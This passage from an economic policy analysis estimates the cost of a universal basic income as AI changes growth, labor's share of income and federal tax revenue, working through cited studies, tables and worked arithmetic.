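Supporters of cash payments make two other replies. Mayors for a Guaranteed Income, a coalition that has backed many of the pilots, argues that money for childcare or a car can help people take jobs. Some of the small trials support this, but the large ones mostly don't. The Economic Security Project's *Guaranteed Income* argues that cash helps most when people are between jobs or facing some other disruption, and lists displacement by AI as a growing risk. This is more plausible, but it seems to support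 temporary or targeted help more than paying everyone all the time.

Many supporters also reject employment as the main test. Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026), an interview with New York Times reporter Eli Tan, covers Bay Area pilots that paid about $1,300 a month. One mother went to community college while housing her own mother and sister, and other parents took their children to an amusement park for the first time. Tan said that such things don't show up in economic data. Vivalt and colleagues also see the main benefits as higher consumption and more choice over how to spend time. Someone who works a few hours less at a bad job to rest benefits, even though GDP falls and other taxpayers cover part of the cost.

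If AI greatly reduces the demand for labor, the argument about work incentives changes. Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, discusses Martin Ford's point that if jobs no longer give consumers buying power, something else will have to. Training and apprenticeships help little if employers don't need the workers afterwards. And when many people compete for each job, one person who stops looking does less harm to the economy, because someone else is likely to take the job.

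The trials can't settle how people would behave in such a world, as Corinth and Mayhew acknowledge. All of them were temporary and took place during the pandemic or soon after it, and most recipients lived among people who still worked for a living. A universal, permanent payment might change what people expect of each other, and AI might change those expectations more.

Daruich and Fernández come closest to a test. They model a riskier economy, in which wages vary more and people are out of work more often, at levels that research on automation suggests. The basic income then does less harm, because people value the insurance it provides more, but the losses are still sizeable. An earlier version of the paper was more favorable. It suggested that a basic income might be a useful transitional policy for people whose skills had become obsolete, while better education prepared the next generation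 for jobs, which assumes that those jobs will exist.

The effect of people working less depends on how much work AI leaves to them. If AI can do most tasks but some still need a person, those tasks limit output, and a tax that leads nurses or electricians to work less could reduce it greatly. If AI can do nearly everything, people's willingness to work matters little, but few of them have wages from which to repay any of the basic income in taxes, so the net cost approaches the full $4.86 trillion.

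## Cost as a share of a larger economy

The gross cost of paying every adult $1,000 a month was 10.9% of GDP at 2024 levels of output. If GDP per person grows at a yearly rate g and the payment at a yearly rate h, both after inflation, then after n years:

> cost share = 10.9% × ((1 + h) ÷ (1 + g))^n

The equation assumes that adults stay the same share of the population. The next table is for a payment that rises only with prices, so h is zero. The last column shows how large the payment could be after ten years if the government kept spending 10.9% of GDP on it.

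| Yearly growth per person | Cost after 10 years | Cost after 20 years | Monthly payment at 10.9% of GDP after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.0% | 7.4% | $1,219 |
| 5% | 6.7% | 4.1% | $1,629 |
| 10% | 4.2% | 1.6% | $2,594 |
| 20% | 1.8% | 0.3% | $6,192 |

Most economists expect growth much closer to the first row than to the others. At 2% growth, the fixed payment would still cost 9.0% of GDP after ten years, compared with total federal revenue of 16.8% of GDP in 2024. In the fastest scenario that Dynan and colleagues consider, AI adds one percentage point to annual productivity growth. GDP is then 9% higher after ten years than it would otherwise have been, 21% higher after twenty and 35% higher after thirty, which would reduce a fixed payment's cost as a share of GDP by 8%, 17% and 26%.

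These are gross costs. The net cost could fall faster if growth raises the other incomes of people near the bottom, as it did between 1967 and 2024, or it could rise if they lose their jobs to AI.

### Testing the $10,000 claim

The $10,000 a month that Miles Brundage mentioned would have cost 109% of GDP in 2024. Output per person would have to rise 7.3-fold, to about $628,000, for the cost to fall to 15% of GDP, which is still nearly as much as all federal revenue.

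| Yearly growth per person | Years until $10,000 a month costs 15% of GDP | Years until it costs 10.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | 116 |
| 5% | 41 | 47 |
| 10% | 21 | 24 |
| 20% | 11 | 13 |

Brundage expected such payments to be feasible "in a few years". For the cost to fall to 15% of GDP within five years, output per person would have to grow 49% a year. For it to fall that far within three years, output per person would have to nearly double every year. Even at the 18% annual growth in Korinek's model of the economy after AGI, it would take twelve years.

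If the $10,000 is not adjusted for inflation, the cost would reach 15% of GDP sooner. With 2% inflation on top of 2% real growth, this would take about 50 years, but $10,000 would then buy only what $3,700 buys now.

The experiments Brundage had in mind are already affordable, since a trial paying 1,000 people $10,000 a month would cost $120 million a year. The headline of Windows Central's *From OpenAI to open wallets* calls the payment "the only way to survive the AI job collapse", but that claim does not appear in the post the article quotes.

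In *Half-automated solarpunk lesbian earth socialism*, the blogger Performative Bafflement estimates a smaller payment, which fits the arithmetic better. In the scenario, AI does half of all white-collar jobs at a third of their current cost, firms respond by creating more such jobs, and GDP rises by about $40 trillion. Corporate taxes at current rates then fund about $35,000 a year for everyone. Paying that to today's population would cost 17% of GDP in a $70 trillion economy.

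The estimate assumes that savings on salaries become taxable profit, although competition would probably pass some of them on to customers as lower prices. It also gives no date for reaching a $70 trillion economy. Growth from $30 trillion would take about 43 years at 2% a year and nine years at 10%. The $35,000 a year is about $2,900 a month, less than a third of Brundage's figure.

### Fixed and indexed payments

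The rule for raising the payment can matter as much as the growth rate. Suppose GDP per person doubles, the population stays the same, and labor's share of output falls from 60% to 40%. Total wages then rise by a third, and capital income triples. A payment that starts at $1,000 a month ends up as follows.

| The payment rises with | Monthly payment | Cost as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Prices only | $1,000 | 5.5% |
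| Wages | $1,333 | 7.3% |
| GDP per person | $2,000 | 10.9% |
| Capital income per person | $3,000 | 16.4% |

*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for the cash benefits that European Union governments pay, which come to 17.6% of value added (a measure close to GDP). In its main scenario, automation raises output by about 12% but wages by only 2.8%. The cost of benefits falls by about 2.0 percentage points of value added if they rise only with prices, and by 1.5 points if they follow wages. If they grow with output, they cost the same share as before. In a variant where the stock of machines can't grow, displaced workers compete for the remaining tasks and wages drop by 9% to 10%. A basic income linked to wages would then shrink as more people came to depend on it.

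The case for a fixed payment is that it guarantees a certain standard of living and costs a smaller share of GDP as the country gets richer. Voters can spend the savings on health care, lower taxes or a larger payment. A payment linked to GDP commits taxpayers to the same share forever, along with any damage the tax rates do to work and investment. It would also fall in a recession, unless the government based it on average GDP over several years.

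People whose only income is a fixed payment fall further behind as the economy grows. In 2024, $12,000 a year was about a seventh of GDP per person. After ten years of 10% growth it would be a nineteenth, and after ten years of 20% growth less than a fortieth. If prices all moved together, recipients could still buy everything they bought before, but would go without things everyone else had come to take for granted.

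This matters more if AI has caused the growth by replacing workers. People with jobs usually share in growth through higher pay, and someone on a low benefit can hope to find work. If there is little work, the payment is the only way many people can share in the growth. A fixed payment is therefore easier to defend when it supplements wages than when it replaces them.

How far recipients of a fixed payment fall behind their neighbors depends on who receives the additional income from growth. In the fastest scenario from Dynan and colleagues, all of it goes to capital owners in the top fifth, and AI doesn't raise the living standards of people who keep their jobs. AI would then make the payment smaller relative to average income, but not relative to an ordinary worker's wage.

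Santens compares a basic income to the dividend a company pays its shareholders. He bases his proposed amount on a RAND study, which he uses to argue that the bottom 90% of Americans were shortchanged by $3.9 trillion in 2023. If the payment is a share of productivity gains, it should presumably grow with them. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, also favor indexing. They warn that a payment fixed in dollars would soon become irrelevant in a growing economy, and consider linking it to output or capital income.

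Growiec and colleagues prefer to tie the payment to capital income in a world where AI can do all essential work. In their model, computers and robots become the bottleneck, and the owners of physical capital eventually receive nearly all income. A payment tied to capital income keeps up with the incomes of the people getting richest, and a constant-rate tax on capital income can pay for it. During the transition, however, its cost rises as a share of GDP, as in the last row of the table. They also expect capital owners to lobby for a payment that grows more slowly than their own income.

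Social Security ties a new retiree's first benefit to wage growth, then raises it only with prices. This works tolerably for a twenty-year retirement, but it would be strange for a payment that starts at 18. If wages grew 2% a year after inflation, a 60-year-old would receive only 44% as much as an 18-year-old.

Congress might raise a basic income payment even if the law fixes its amount. Dynan and colleagues find that nondefense discretionary spending (the part Congress sets each year) and benefit programs outside Social Security and health care have shown no trend relative to GDP for six decades, so they think some of the budget improvement expected from faster growth may be illusory. In their first scenario, faster growth lowers federal debt by 39% of GDP after thirty years, and about three quarters of that reduction comes from spending that lags behind GDP. The low percentages for a fixed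 basic income also assume that spending lags behind GDP. A payment of $1,000 a month would cost 1.8% of GDP after a decade of 20% annual growth, but voters in a country six times as rich would probably have demanded a larger payment.

A government could instead start with a smaller payment and let it grow with the economy. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) uses a transfer of 11% of GDP as its benchmark, about the cost of $1,000 a month today, and also tests a target of 5%. The lower target reduces the level AI must reach in the paper's model by about 40%. In 2024, 5% of GDP would have paid every adult $457 a month. The payment would reach $1,000 once GDP per person had grown 2.2-fold, which takes about eight years at 10% growth and 40 years at 2%. The program would never cost taxpayers more than 5% of GDP, but people who lost their jobs early would get very little.

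### What a fixed payment buys

A payment indexed to average prices can lose buying power if rents rise while other things get cheaper, because someone living on $1,000 a month spends a larger share of their income on rent than the average household does. The example below uses invented numbers.

| | Price change | Share of average household's spending | Recipient's spending before | Cost of the same things after |
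|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufactured goods and software | −40% | 50% | $300 | $180 |
| Rent | +50% | 30% | $550 | $825 |
| Personal care | +25% | 20% | $150 | $188 |
| Total | 0% | 100% | $1,000 | $1,193 |

Average prices haven't changed, so the payment stays at $1,000, but the recipient now needs $1,193 to buy the same things. After paying the rent, the recipient has $175 left for goods and care that cost $368. Recipients would buy more of what had become cheap, which would make the loss somewhat smaller than $193, but they can't easily substitute software for housing.

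Raising the payment to $1,193 would fix this. If GDP per person had doubled in the meantime, the larger payment would cost 6.5% of GDP instead of 5.5%, still well below the original 10.9%. Growth stops reducing this share only if the total cost of what recipients buy rises as fast as GDP per person.

Whether automation raises rents at all depends on how people respond to cheaper goods. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models an economy with automated goods, something in fixed supply such as land, and everything else. Households divide what they don't spend on automated goods between land and everything else in a constant proportion, so:

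> total rent = constant × (resources available − spending on automated goods)

Suppose automated goods take $40 of every $100 of resources. If cheaper production reduces this to $20, the remainder grows from $60 to $80, and rents rise by a third. But if lower prices lead people to buy so much more that automated goods take $50, the remainder shrinks to $50 and rents fall by a sixth. Song tests the model only on simulated economies, so the results can't show which response is more likely.

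A basic income could also raise rents by itself. In Song's model, transferring money between people raises the price of a good in fixed supply if the recipient spends more of each extra dollar on it than the payer would. This seems likely for housing when money moves from rich to poor, though new construction would limit the effect over time.

Care becomes more expensive for a different reason, known as the Baumol effect. If automation raises wages elsewhere, a nursing home has to pay more to keep its staff, even if each worker looks after no more people than before. In the main scenario of Bastani and colleagues' model, public services such as health care and education become only 1.5% more expensive relative to private goods. When wages fall instead, these services become cheaper, so a basic income would buy more, but the people providing the care would earn less.

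In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas expects people to spend a growing share of their money on things whose value depends on the human who provides them. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that this "relational sector" is a good candidate to stay scarce because humans are naturally scarce. Fortune (2026) connects the idea to Starbucks's emphasis on human contact. People on a basic income can do without a barista, but those who need help getting dressed because of a disability have less choice.

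Musk, quoted in Quartz, takes the opposite view and predicts that everyone will have "the best medical care, food, home, transport and everything else". AI could plausibly make good medical advice almost free, and robots could build houses, grow food and drive people around. If they did, the prices in the example would fall and the $1,000 would buy more. But not everyone can have the best home, since homes are desirable partly for their location.

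Rent pays for both a building and the land under it. Suppose robots halve the cost of building and upkeep while land becomes 50% more expensive. Rent then falls by 10% where land accounts for 40% of it, but rises by 20% in an expensive city where land accounts for 70%. Performative Bafflement replies that people on a basic income can move to cheap places in America or abroad, because they no longer need to live near a job. This would work well for a healthy single person with few ties, but less well for people who look after relatives or rely on a particular hospital, and for the many recipients who would still be working.

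Personal care may be harder to automate than construction. Dynan and colleagues expect machines to provide more care, but expect demand for human care to stay high because the population is aging and the emotional side of the work is hard to automate.

### Timing and aging

Few forecasts of explosive growth imply that it will start immediately, and it may not last. In the next table, GDP per person grows by 10% a year during the boom and by 1.5%, roughly CBO's projection, in every other year. The payment stays at $1,000 a month in real terms.

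| Years of 10% growth | Cost after 5 years | Cost after 10 years | Cost after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1% | 9.4% | 8.1% |
| Years 1–5 | 6.8% | 6.3% | 5.4% |
| Years 11–15 | 10.1% | 9.4% | 5.4% |
| Years 1–10 | 6.8% | 4.2% | 3.6% |
| Years 11–20 | 10.1% | 9.4% | 3.6% |

After twenty years, the cost as a share of GDP depends only on how long the boom lasted. With a five-year boom, the payment costs 5.4% of GDP whether the boom came early or late, because the gains remain after growth slows. A ten-year boom lowers the cost to 3.6%.

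If the government begins paying now, the cost over the first decade depends on when the boom starts. The payment costs an average of 7.4% of GDP if a five-year boom starts at once, and 10.1% if it starts ten years later. Borrowing the difference would add debt worth roughly a quarter of a year's GDP, before interest. A government that waits for the growth before paying avoids this risk, but leaves people without the payment if jobs disappear before output rises.

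Population aging raises the cost as a share of GDP in two ways. As families have fewer children, adults, who receive the full payment, make up a larger share of the population. If adults had made up 81% of the population in 2024 instead of 78.5%, the cost would have been 11.3% of GDP. A larger share of retirees also lowers output per person. If the share of people who work also fell by a twentieth and each worker produced as much as before, the cost would rise to 11.9%. CBO's growth projection already accounts for the smaller workforce, so subtracting that effect from the projection would count it twice.

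Older people also need more from other programs. Bastani and colleagues cite an official projection that age-related public spending in the European Union will rise by 1.2% of GDP between 2022 and 2070. In the United States, health care costs have historically grown faster than GDP, so part of any growth may go to Medicare before it can fund a basic income.

If AI let machines do most of the work, the shrinking workforce of an aging population would hardly reduce GDP per person. Aging would then affect the cost of a basic income mainly through the number of adults and the demand for care. But older recipients are also likely to spend the most on personal care, so if care became more expensive, a payment indexed to average prices would be least reliable at covering their expenses.

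## Labor's share of output and the transfer that would make up workers' losses

Another way to size a basic income is to calculate the transfer that would keep workers' total income where it would have been without AI. That amount depends on growth and on the labor share, the part of national output that goes to workers as pay and benefits.

Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, published a calculation of this kind in September 2026 in the paper *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*, which he summarizes in a Marginal Revolution post of the same name. Tabarrok thinks many people are probably wrong to expect that AI will raise output enormously while workers get poorer, and that only massive redistribution could make them whole. His reason is that a smaller share of a much larger economy can still be more money.

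### How far the labor share can fall

Suppose GDP per person is Y today and workers receive 60% of it. Without AI, output per person grows by 2% a year and the share stays the same, so after ten years workers' income per resident is 0.60 × Y × 1.02^10. With AI, output grows at a rate g and the labor share ends up at s, which gives s × Y × (1 + g)^10. Setting the two equal removes Y:

> lowest labor share without a loss = 60% × (1.02 ÷ (1 + g))^10

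At 5% growth, the labor share can fall to about 45% before workers as a group lose anything, and at 10% growth it can fall to 28%. If the actual share is below this level, the transfer needed to make up workers' losses, as a share of GDP, is the difference between the two.

Tabarrok applies the calculation to three stylized views of AI.

| View | Yearly growth | Labor share after 10 years | Transfer needed |
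|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist, after Acemoglu | 2.1% | 56.6% | 2.7% of GDP |
| Optimist, after Tabarrok and like-minded economists | 4.1% | 51.4% | None |
| Techno-optimist, after Amodei | 10% | 22.9% | 5.3% of GDP |

In the pessimist's economy, AI displaces few workers but adds so little to growth that workers still end up worse off. In the techno-optimist's economy, AI displaces three quarters of labor income, yet the gap is only 5.3 percentage points (28.2% minus 22.9%). Tabarrok finds this the most surprising result.

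After ten years of 10% growth, GDP per person would be about $223,000 in 2024 dollars. A transfer of 5.3% of GDP would then give every resident, including children, $11,800 a year, or roughly $990 a month. That is almost the same as the familiar figure of $1,000 a month. Paying everyone $1,000 a month in 2024 would have cost 13.9% of GDP.

Making up workers' losses is a modest standard, though. In the techno-optimist's economy, workers' income per resident before the transfer is about $51,000, slightly less than in 2024. The transfer raises it to $63,000, the level it would have reached with 2% growth, and owners of capital keep everything AI adds beyond that. Even if they pay for the whole transfer, their income per resident is nearly four times what it would have been without AI. Restoring workers' 60% share of output would take a transfer of 37% of GDP.

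### Total income and individual losses

A payment of $990 a month would not fully compensate every displaced worker. An unemployed office worker who would have earned $75,000 in the tenth year would get back about 16% of that pay. Shareholders would receive the same $990 a month, as would electricians whose wages had risen. A couple with two children would receive $47,000 a year between them, much more than a single person.

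The transfer is small because it covers only the net loss in pay, after some workers' gains are subtracted from others' losses. Suppose ten workers would each have earned $100,000 without AI. In the techno-optimist's economy, their total pay drops from $1 million to about $812,000, so $188,000 would restore it. If five of them have lost all their pay, the other five earn $162,400 each. Sharing the $188,000 equally among all ten leaves the five without jobs on $18,800 each and the others on $181,200. Replacing all of the lost pay would take $500,000, which corresponds to 14% of GDP. The government could raise the remaining $312,000 from the five who gained, but that would take their entire gain.

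*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) estimates how large these differences could be. Its model, published by the Anthropic Institute, divides workers into cognitive occupations (managers, professionals, sales and office staff) and all others. AI can take over cognitive tasks directly, and the workers it displaces must look for jobs elsewhere. The table shows the results for the start of 2030, mostly compared with an economy without AI.

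| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labor share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total labor income | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total pay in cognitive occupations | −0.3% | −4.6% | −31.0% |
| Wage in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, workers as a group need no transfer, although nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, welcomes the result for total income as confirmation of his central point. He also reports that restoring pay in cognitive occupations would take about 9% of GDP, and that Korinek and colleagues see no precedent for compensating people on that scale for technological change.

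Tabarrok considers this too pessimistic because governments have raised large sums before. He cites US unemployment benefits, which reached about 2.5% of GDP in 2020, and Britain's payments to slaveowners after abolition, which came to roughly 5% of GDP. Neither example is very reassuring, because the unemployment benefits were temporary and less than a third of what the extreme scenario requires, and the British settlement was a single payment to people with great political influence.

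Tabarrok also points out that much of the adjustment can happen without retraining, as accountants retire and young people go into nursing instead. If careers last 40 years, about 2.5% of workers retire each year, or 9% between mid-2026 and the start of 2030. Cognitive employment falls by 21.5% over that period in the extreme scenario, so retirement would cover less than half of the fall even if firms replaced none of the retirees. Tabarrok accepts that this kind of adjustment does little by 2030 and expects it to matter more over ten years.

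When he ran the model for ten years, only the modest scenario required a transfer to workers as a group. But Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030, largely because their model leaves out rapid progress in robotics. In the model, displaced office workers move into physical jobs, where wages are rising. If robots took those jobs too, the ten-year projection would be much too favorable.

Tabarrok also suggests helping workers by replacing federal payroll taxes, which raise about 6% of GDP, with a consumption tax that people living on capital income would also pay. If workers receive 45% of GDP and account for the same share of consumption, they would pay 45 cents of each dollar of tax shifted, leaving them 55 cents better off.

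Replacing payroll taxes with a consumption tax would help people who still have jobs, but payroll taxes shrink along with wages. They take about a tenth of labor income today, so at a labor share of 22.9% they would raise only 2.3% of GDP. Abolishing them would give workers a net gain of 1.8% of GDP, about a third of the 5.3% they need. People without jobs would save no payroll tax and would still pay the consumption tax. Tabarrok agrees that they would need direct payments.

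### Losses before the tenth year

The transfer needed to make up workers' losses can be much larger in earlier years than in the tenth. The next table compares two paths for the labor share in the techno-optimist's economy, which grows 10% every year. The share falls steadily from 60% to 22.9% over ten years on the first path, and reaches 22.9% after five years and stays there on the second.

| Year | Transfer if the share falls over 10 years | Transfer if the share falls over 5 years |
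|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 3.1% of GDP |
| 3 | None | 10.1% |
| 5 | None | 18.2% |
| 7 | 1.3% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 5.3% | 5.3% |

With the faster fall in labor's share, the transfer peaks at 18.2% of GDP, which is more than all federal revenue in 2024. A government that had planned for 5.3% would be short by 12.9% of GDP at the peak, when the most people were losing income. If the labor share then stayed at 22.9% and growth continued at 10%, the transfer would become unnecessary in the thirteenth year. That is a strong argument for borrowing through the transition, provided lenders believe the growth will last.

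Growth might also come later than the job losses, as Martin Ford fears. For each year that growth is 2% instead of 10%, the lowest labor share at which workers lose no income rises by about 8%.

### When labor's share falls without faster growth

The calculation is most sensitive to a large fall in the labor share combined with ordinary growth. The next table shows the transfer needed after ten years, as a share of GDP.

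| Labor share after 10 years | 2% growth | 3% growth | 5% growth | 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 5% | None | None | None |
| 45% | 15% | 9% | None | None |
| 30% | 30% | 24% | 15% | None |
| 22.9% | 37% | 32% | 22% | 5% |

A labor share of 45% does not hurt workers as a group at 5% growth, but at 2% growth it leaves them short by 15% of GDP, or about $1,310 a month for every resident. The payment needed to cover this shortfall is a third larger than the techno-optimist's and must come from an economy less than half the size. Marginal Revolution concedes that redistribution becomes "very difficult" in this case.

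AI could sharply reduce workers' pay while barely raising output if it were only slightly cheaper than the people it replaced. If a firm replaces $100 of labor with $95 of AI services, workers lose $100 of income and the economy saves $5. If firms did this to a quarter of all work, workers would lose pay worth 15% of GDP, and output would rise by less than 1%. Workers would lose less if those displaced found other jobs, since their new wages would raise the labor share again. This outcome also becomes less likely as AI gets cheaper, because the savings grow. But AI companies may pass those savings on only if they face competition, since a company with few rivals could charge almost as much as the workers had cost.

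The United States has already seen a smaller version of this. The labor share in the nonfarm business sector fell from 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026) to 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026). If workers had kept their 2000 share of the same output, they would now receive about a fifth more. The sector is roughly three quarters of the economy, so the difference is about 8% of GDP, more than the techno-optimist's transfer. Some of the causes of the decline may also have raised output, in which case the true loss is smaller.

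The latest decline has been quick, as the share was still 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026. Over the year to the third quarter, output per hour rose by 2.4%, while hourly pay rose by only 0.7% after inflation. By a broader measure, workers' share also fell, with pay and benefits down to 49.6% of gross domestic income (all income earned in producing GDP), and 2026 is on course to be the first year since 1929 in which they make up less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

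Most of the fall in labor's share since 2000 came before generative AI, so it would be premature to blame AI for it. Haver Analytics, an economic data firm, looked at figures up to early 2026 and concluded that the expected AI-driven decline "hasn't happened yet." The share has dropped by a point since then, but prices rose unusually fast in the second quarter, and profits tend to gain at first when pay lags behind prices. Crosby notes that corporate profits rose 9% in that quarter.

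A starting labor share of 60% is reasonable. The official share is compensation divided by the market value of the sector's output, which includes sales taxes and similar charges that neither workers nor owners receive (Nordqvist 2026, *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*). Haver Analytics removes those charges and gets a share that fell from 69% in 2000 to 61% in 2022. The starting share matters less than the growth rate. If the labor share started at 52.7% and fell by the same proportion as in the techno-optimist's economy, the transfer would be 4.7% of GDP instead of 5.3%.

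### Why a basic income might not slow automation

So far the labor share and the growth rate have been assumptions, but firms decide how much work to automate, and a basic income could affect their decisions. Martin Ford argues that a basic income would give displaced workers the money to buy what machines produce. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) finds that, in its model, a basic income does support demand but leaves the incentive to automate unchanged.

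The model has a number of identical firms that compete in one industry. A firm that replaces a worker keeps all of the savings, while the worker's lost spending reduces sales at every firm. Suppose the worker earned $100, AI does the same task for $30, and the worker recovers 30% of the lost pay through a new job or benefits. If workers spend half of their income on the industry's products, then:

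> savings to the firm = $100 − $30 = $70
>
> lost sales for the industry = 0.5 × 0.7 × $100 = $35

With ten firms, the one that automates bears only $3.50 of the lost sales, so it gains $66.50, while all ten together gain $35. Each further task is harder to hand over to AI, so firms eventually stop automating, but well past the level that would maximize their combined profits. With these numbers and very many firms, they automate twice that level. Every firm may understand this and still automate too much, because a firm that holds back alone gives up the savings while its rivals' layoffs still reduce its sales.

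A basic income raises sales at all ten firms by the same amount, whether or not they automate. Replacing one more worker still saves a firm $70 and costs it $3.50 in lost sales, so firms replace just as many workers as before, although people have more to live on and firms earn higher profits. Those profits could attract new firms, which would reduce each firm's share of the lost sales and lead to slightly more automation.

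Payments that go only to displaced workers, by contrast, can narrow the gap between what is good for one firm and what is good for all of them. If wage insurance raised the recovered share of pay from 30% to 60%, the lost sales would fall from $35 to $20. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on each automated task removes the gap completely. In the example, the tax would be $31.50, the part of the $35 in lost sales that falls on the other nine firms. A tax on profits wouldn't work, because it takes the same fraction of a firm's profit however much the firm automates.

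Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas caution that the result does not apply to every kind of basic income, and the method of financing could change it. They assume the money comes from general revenue. Under the 50% take-back rate in the net-cost estimate, someone who lost a $30,000 job would also stop paying $15,000 in tax, so their income would fall by only $15,000. In the model, this works like wage insurance, as long as the government doesn't make up the missing revenue by taxing other customers of the same firms.

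The size of the problem is also uncertain. The basic model assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the industry. Excess automation falls when Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let owners spend some, and in a real boom owners would probably invest heavily. The model also measures income in dollars, so it understates what consumers gain when better AI makes products cheaper. Its results support adding other policies to a basic income more than they support rejecting one.

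Korinek and colleagues leave out the possibility that layoffs reduce demand and cause more layoffs. If this effect is large, the labor share could fall as far as in their extreme scenario while GDP grew more slowly. Workers as a group would then need a transfer, which would weaken the reassuring part of Tabarrok's calculation.

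## How much extra tax revenue growth brings under existing law

Even if Congress leaves tax law unchanged, the government collects more tax as the economy grows. Federal revenue came to about 17% of GDP in fiscal 2026, so as a first approximation each extra dollar of output brings the Treasury 17 cents.

### From GDP to federal revenue

Most federal revenue comes from taxes people pay on their own incomes. The table shows each source of revenue as a share of GDP, from CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026).

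| Source | Fiscal 2025 (actual) | Fiscal 2026 (projected) | Fiscal 2036 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual income taxes | 8.7% | 8.6% | 9.1% |
| Payroll taxes | 5.8% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| Corporate income taxes | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Customs duties | 0.6% | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| Other | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Total | 17.2% | 17.5% | 17.8% |

Actual revenue in fiscal 2026 was about $200 billion below this projection, and lower tariff income more than accounts for the gap. CBO expected $418 billion from customs duties. The Supreme Court then struck down many of the new tariffs and the Treasury refunded $145 billion, leaving net tariff income of about $173 billion, according to Burns (2026) in *US annual budget gap hits nearly $2 trillion, largest in 5 years*.

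The tax raised from an extra dollar depends on who receives it. Suppose a company spends $100 more on an employee who earns $75,000. Payroll taxes take about $14 of it, and federal income tax, at 22%, takes about $20. If the company keeps the $100 as profit instead, it owes at most $21 in corporate tax. It owes nothing on that profit that year if it spends it all on new chips, because firms can now deduct the cost of equipment immediately. Shareholders pay tax on a rise in the share price only when they sell, usually at a lower rate than on wages, and pension funds and most foreign owners pay none.

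Average tax rates follow the same pattern. CBO puts domestic corporate profits at 11.1% of GDP, so corporate tax takes only about 12% of them. Payroll taxes equal about 14% of wages and salaries, before any income tax. Corporate tax raised much more in 1962, at 3.5% of GDP, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FY2027 President’s Budget in Historical Context*.

### Extra revenue after ten years

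If revenue stays at 17% of GDP, then:

> extra revenue = 17% × (GDP with AI − GDP without AI)

The table shows the extra revenue relative to the GDP the country would have had without AI, assuming that GDP per person would have grown by 2% a year. The last column shows the monthly payment to every adult that the extra revenue would cover.

| Yearly growth with AI | How much larger the economy is after 10 years | Extra revenue | Monthly payment it covers |
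|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10% | 1.7% | $190 |
| 5% | 34% | 5.7% | $640 |
| 10% | 113% | 19.2% | $2,140 |

Paying every adult $1,000 a month would cost about 9.0% of the same no-AI GDP. This is the gross cost, which is the right comparison because existing law has no take-back tax. Extra revenue falls well short of this cost at 5% growth, equals it at about 6.4%, and is more than twice as large at 10%.

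Most forecasts are far below that. The median economist in the survey by Karger and colleagues expected growth of 3.3% a year if AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030. Ten years of growth at that rate, instead of CBO's 1.8%, would bring in enough extra tax revenue to pay every adult about $280 a month.

The extra revenue also takes time to build up. At 5% growth, it first covers $1,000 a month in the fourteenth year, and at 10%, in the sixth. At 5% growth, a government that started paying immediately and borrowed the difference would add debt of roughly 43% of GDP by the thirteenth year, before interest. In testimony to the Senate, Gimbel (2026) uses the rule of thumb that each additional percentage point of debt relative to GDP raises ten-year interest rates by 0.02 points. By that rule, the borrowing would raise them by almost 0.9 points.

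It is reasonable to assume that tax revenue stays at 17% of GDP in the long run. Dynan and colleagues find no trend in revenue as a share of GDP over the past six decades. In principle, growth should raise the share slightly, because tax brackets rise only with prices, so growing real incomes push people into higher ones. CBO estimates that an extra half a percentage point of productivity growth every year would raise revenue by only 0.14% of GDP after three decades, beyond the revenue from the larger GDP itself.

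### When the growth goes to capital

The constant share is less safe if AI moves income from workers to owners. A simple model gives a sense of the size of the problem. Suppose three quarters of the individual income tax falls on pay and the rest on dividends, capital gains and other returns to ownership. With a labor share of 60%, federal taxes then take about 20% of labor income and 9% of capital income. Tariffs and other sources add about 1.4% of GDP:

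> revenue share = 20% × labor share + 9% × capital share + 1.4%

At today's labor and capital shares, the formula gives 17%. Each percentage point of GDP that moves from labor to capital lowers tax revenue by 0.11% of GDP. The next table applies the formula to labor shares from Tabarrok's calculation and the examples based on it.

| Yearly growth | Labor share after 10 years | Extra revenue if the share stays at 60% | Extra revenue after the fall | Monthly payment it covers |
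|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 45% | None | −1.7% | None |
| 5% | 45% | 5.7% | 3.5% | $390 |
| 10% | 22.9% | 19.2% | 10.5% | $1,170 |

At 2% growth, revenue falls as more people need help. At 5%, the government gains revenue, but about two fifths less than it would if labor kept its share of income. At 10%, the economy is so much larger that the revenue would cover $1,000 a month even with most income going to capital.

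The Budget Lab at Yale, a nonpartisan research center, reached a similar conclusion with a much more detailed model. In *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*, Iselin and Nunn (2026) estimate that rapid AI growth could raise federal revenue by up to $216 billion in 2030, or 3.3%. That would be about $67 a month for each adult. The gain would be roughly twice as large if labor and capital kept their 2026 shares of income.

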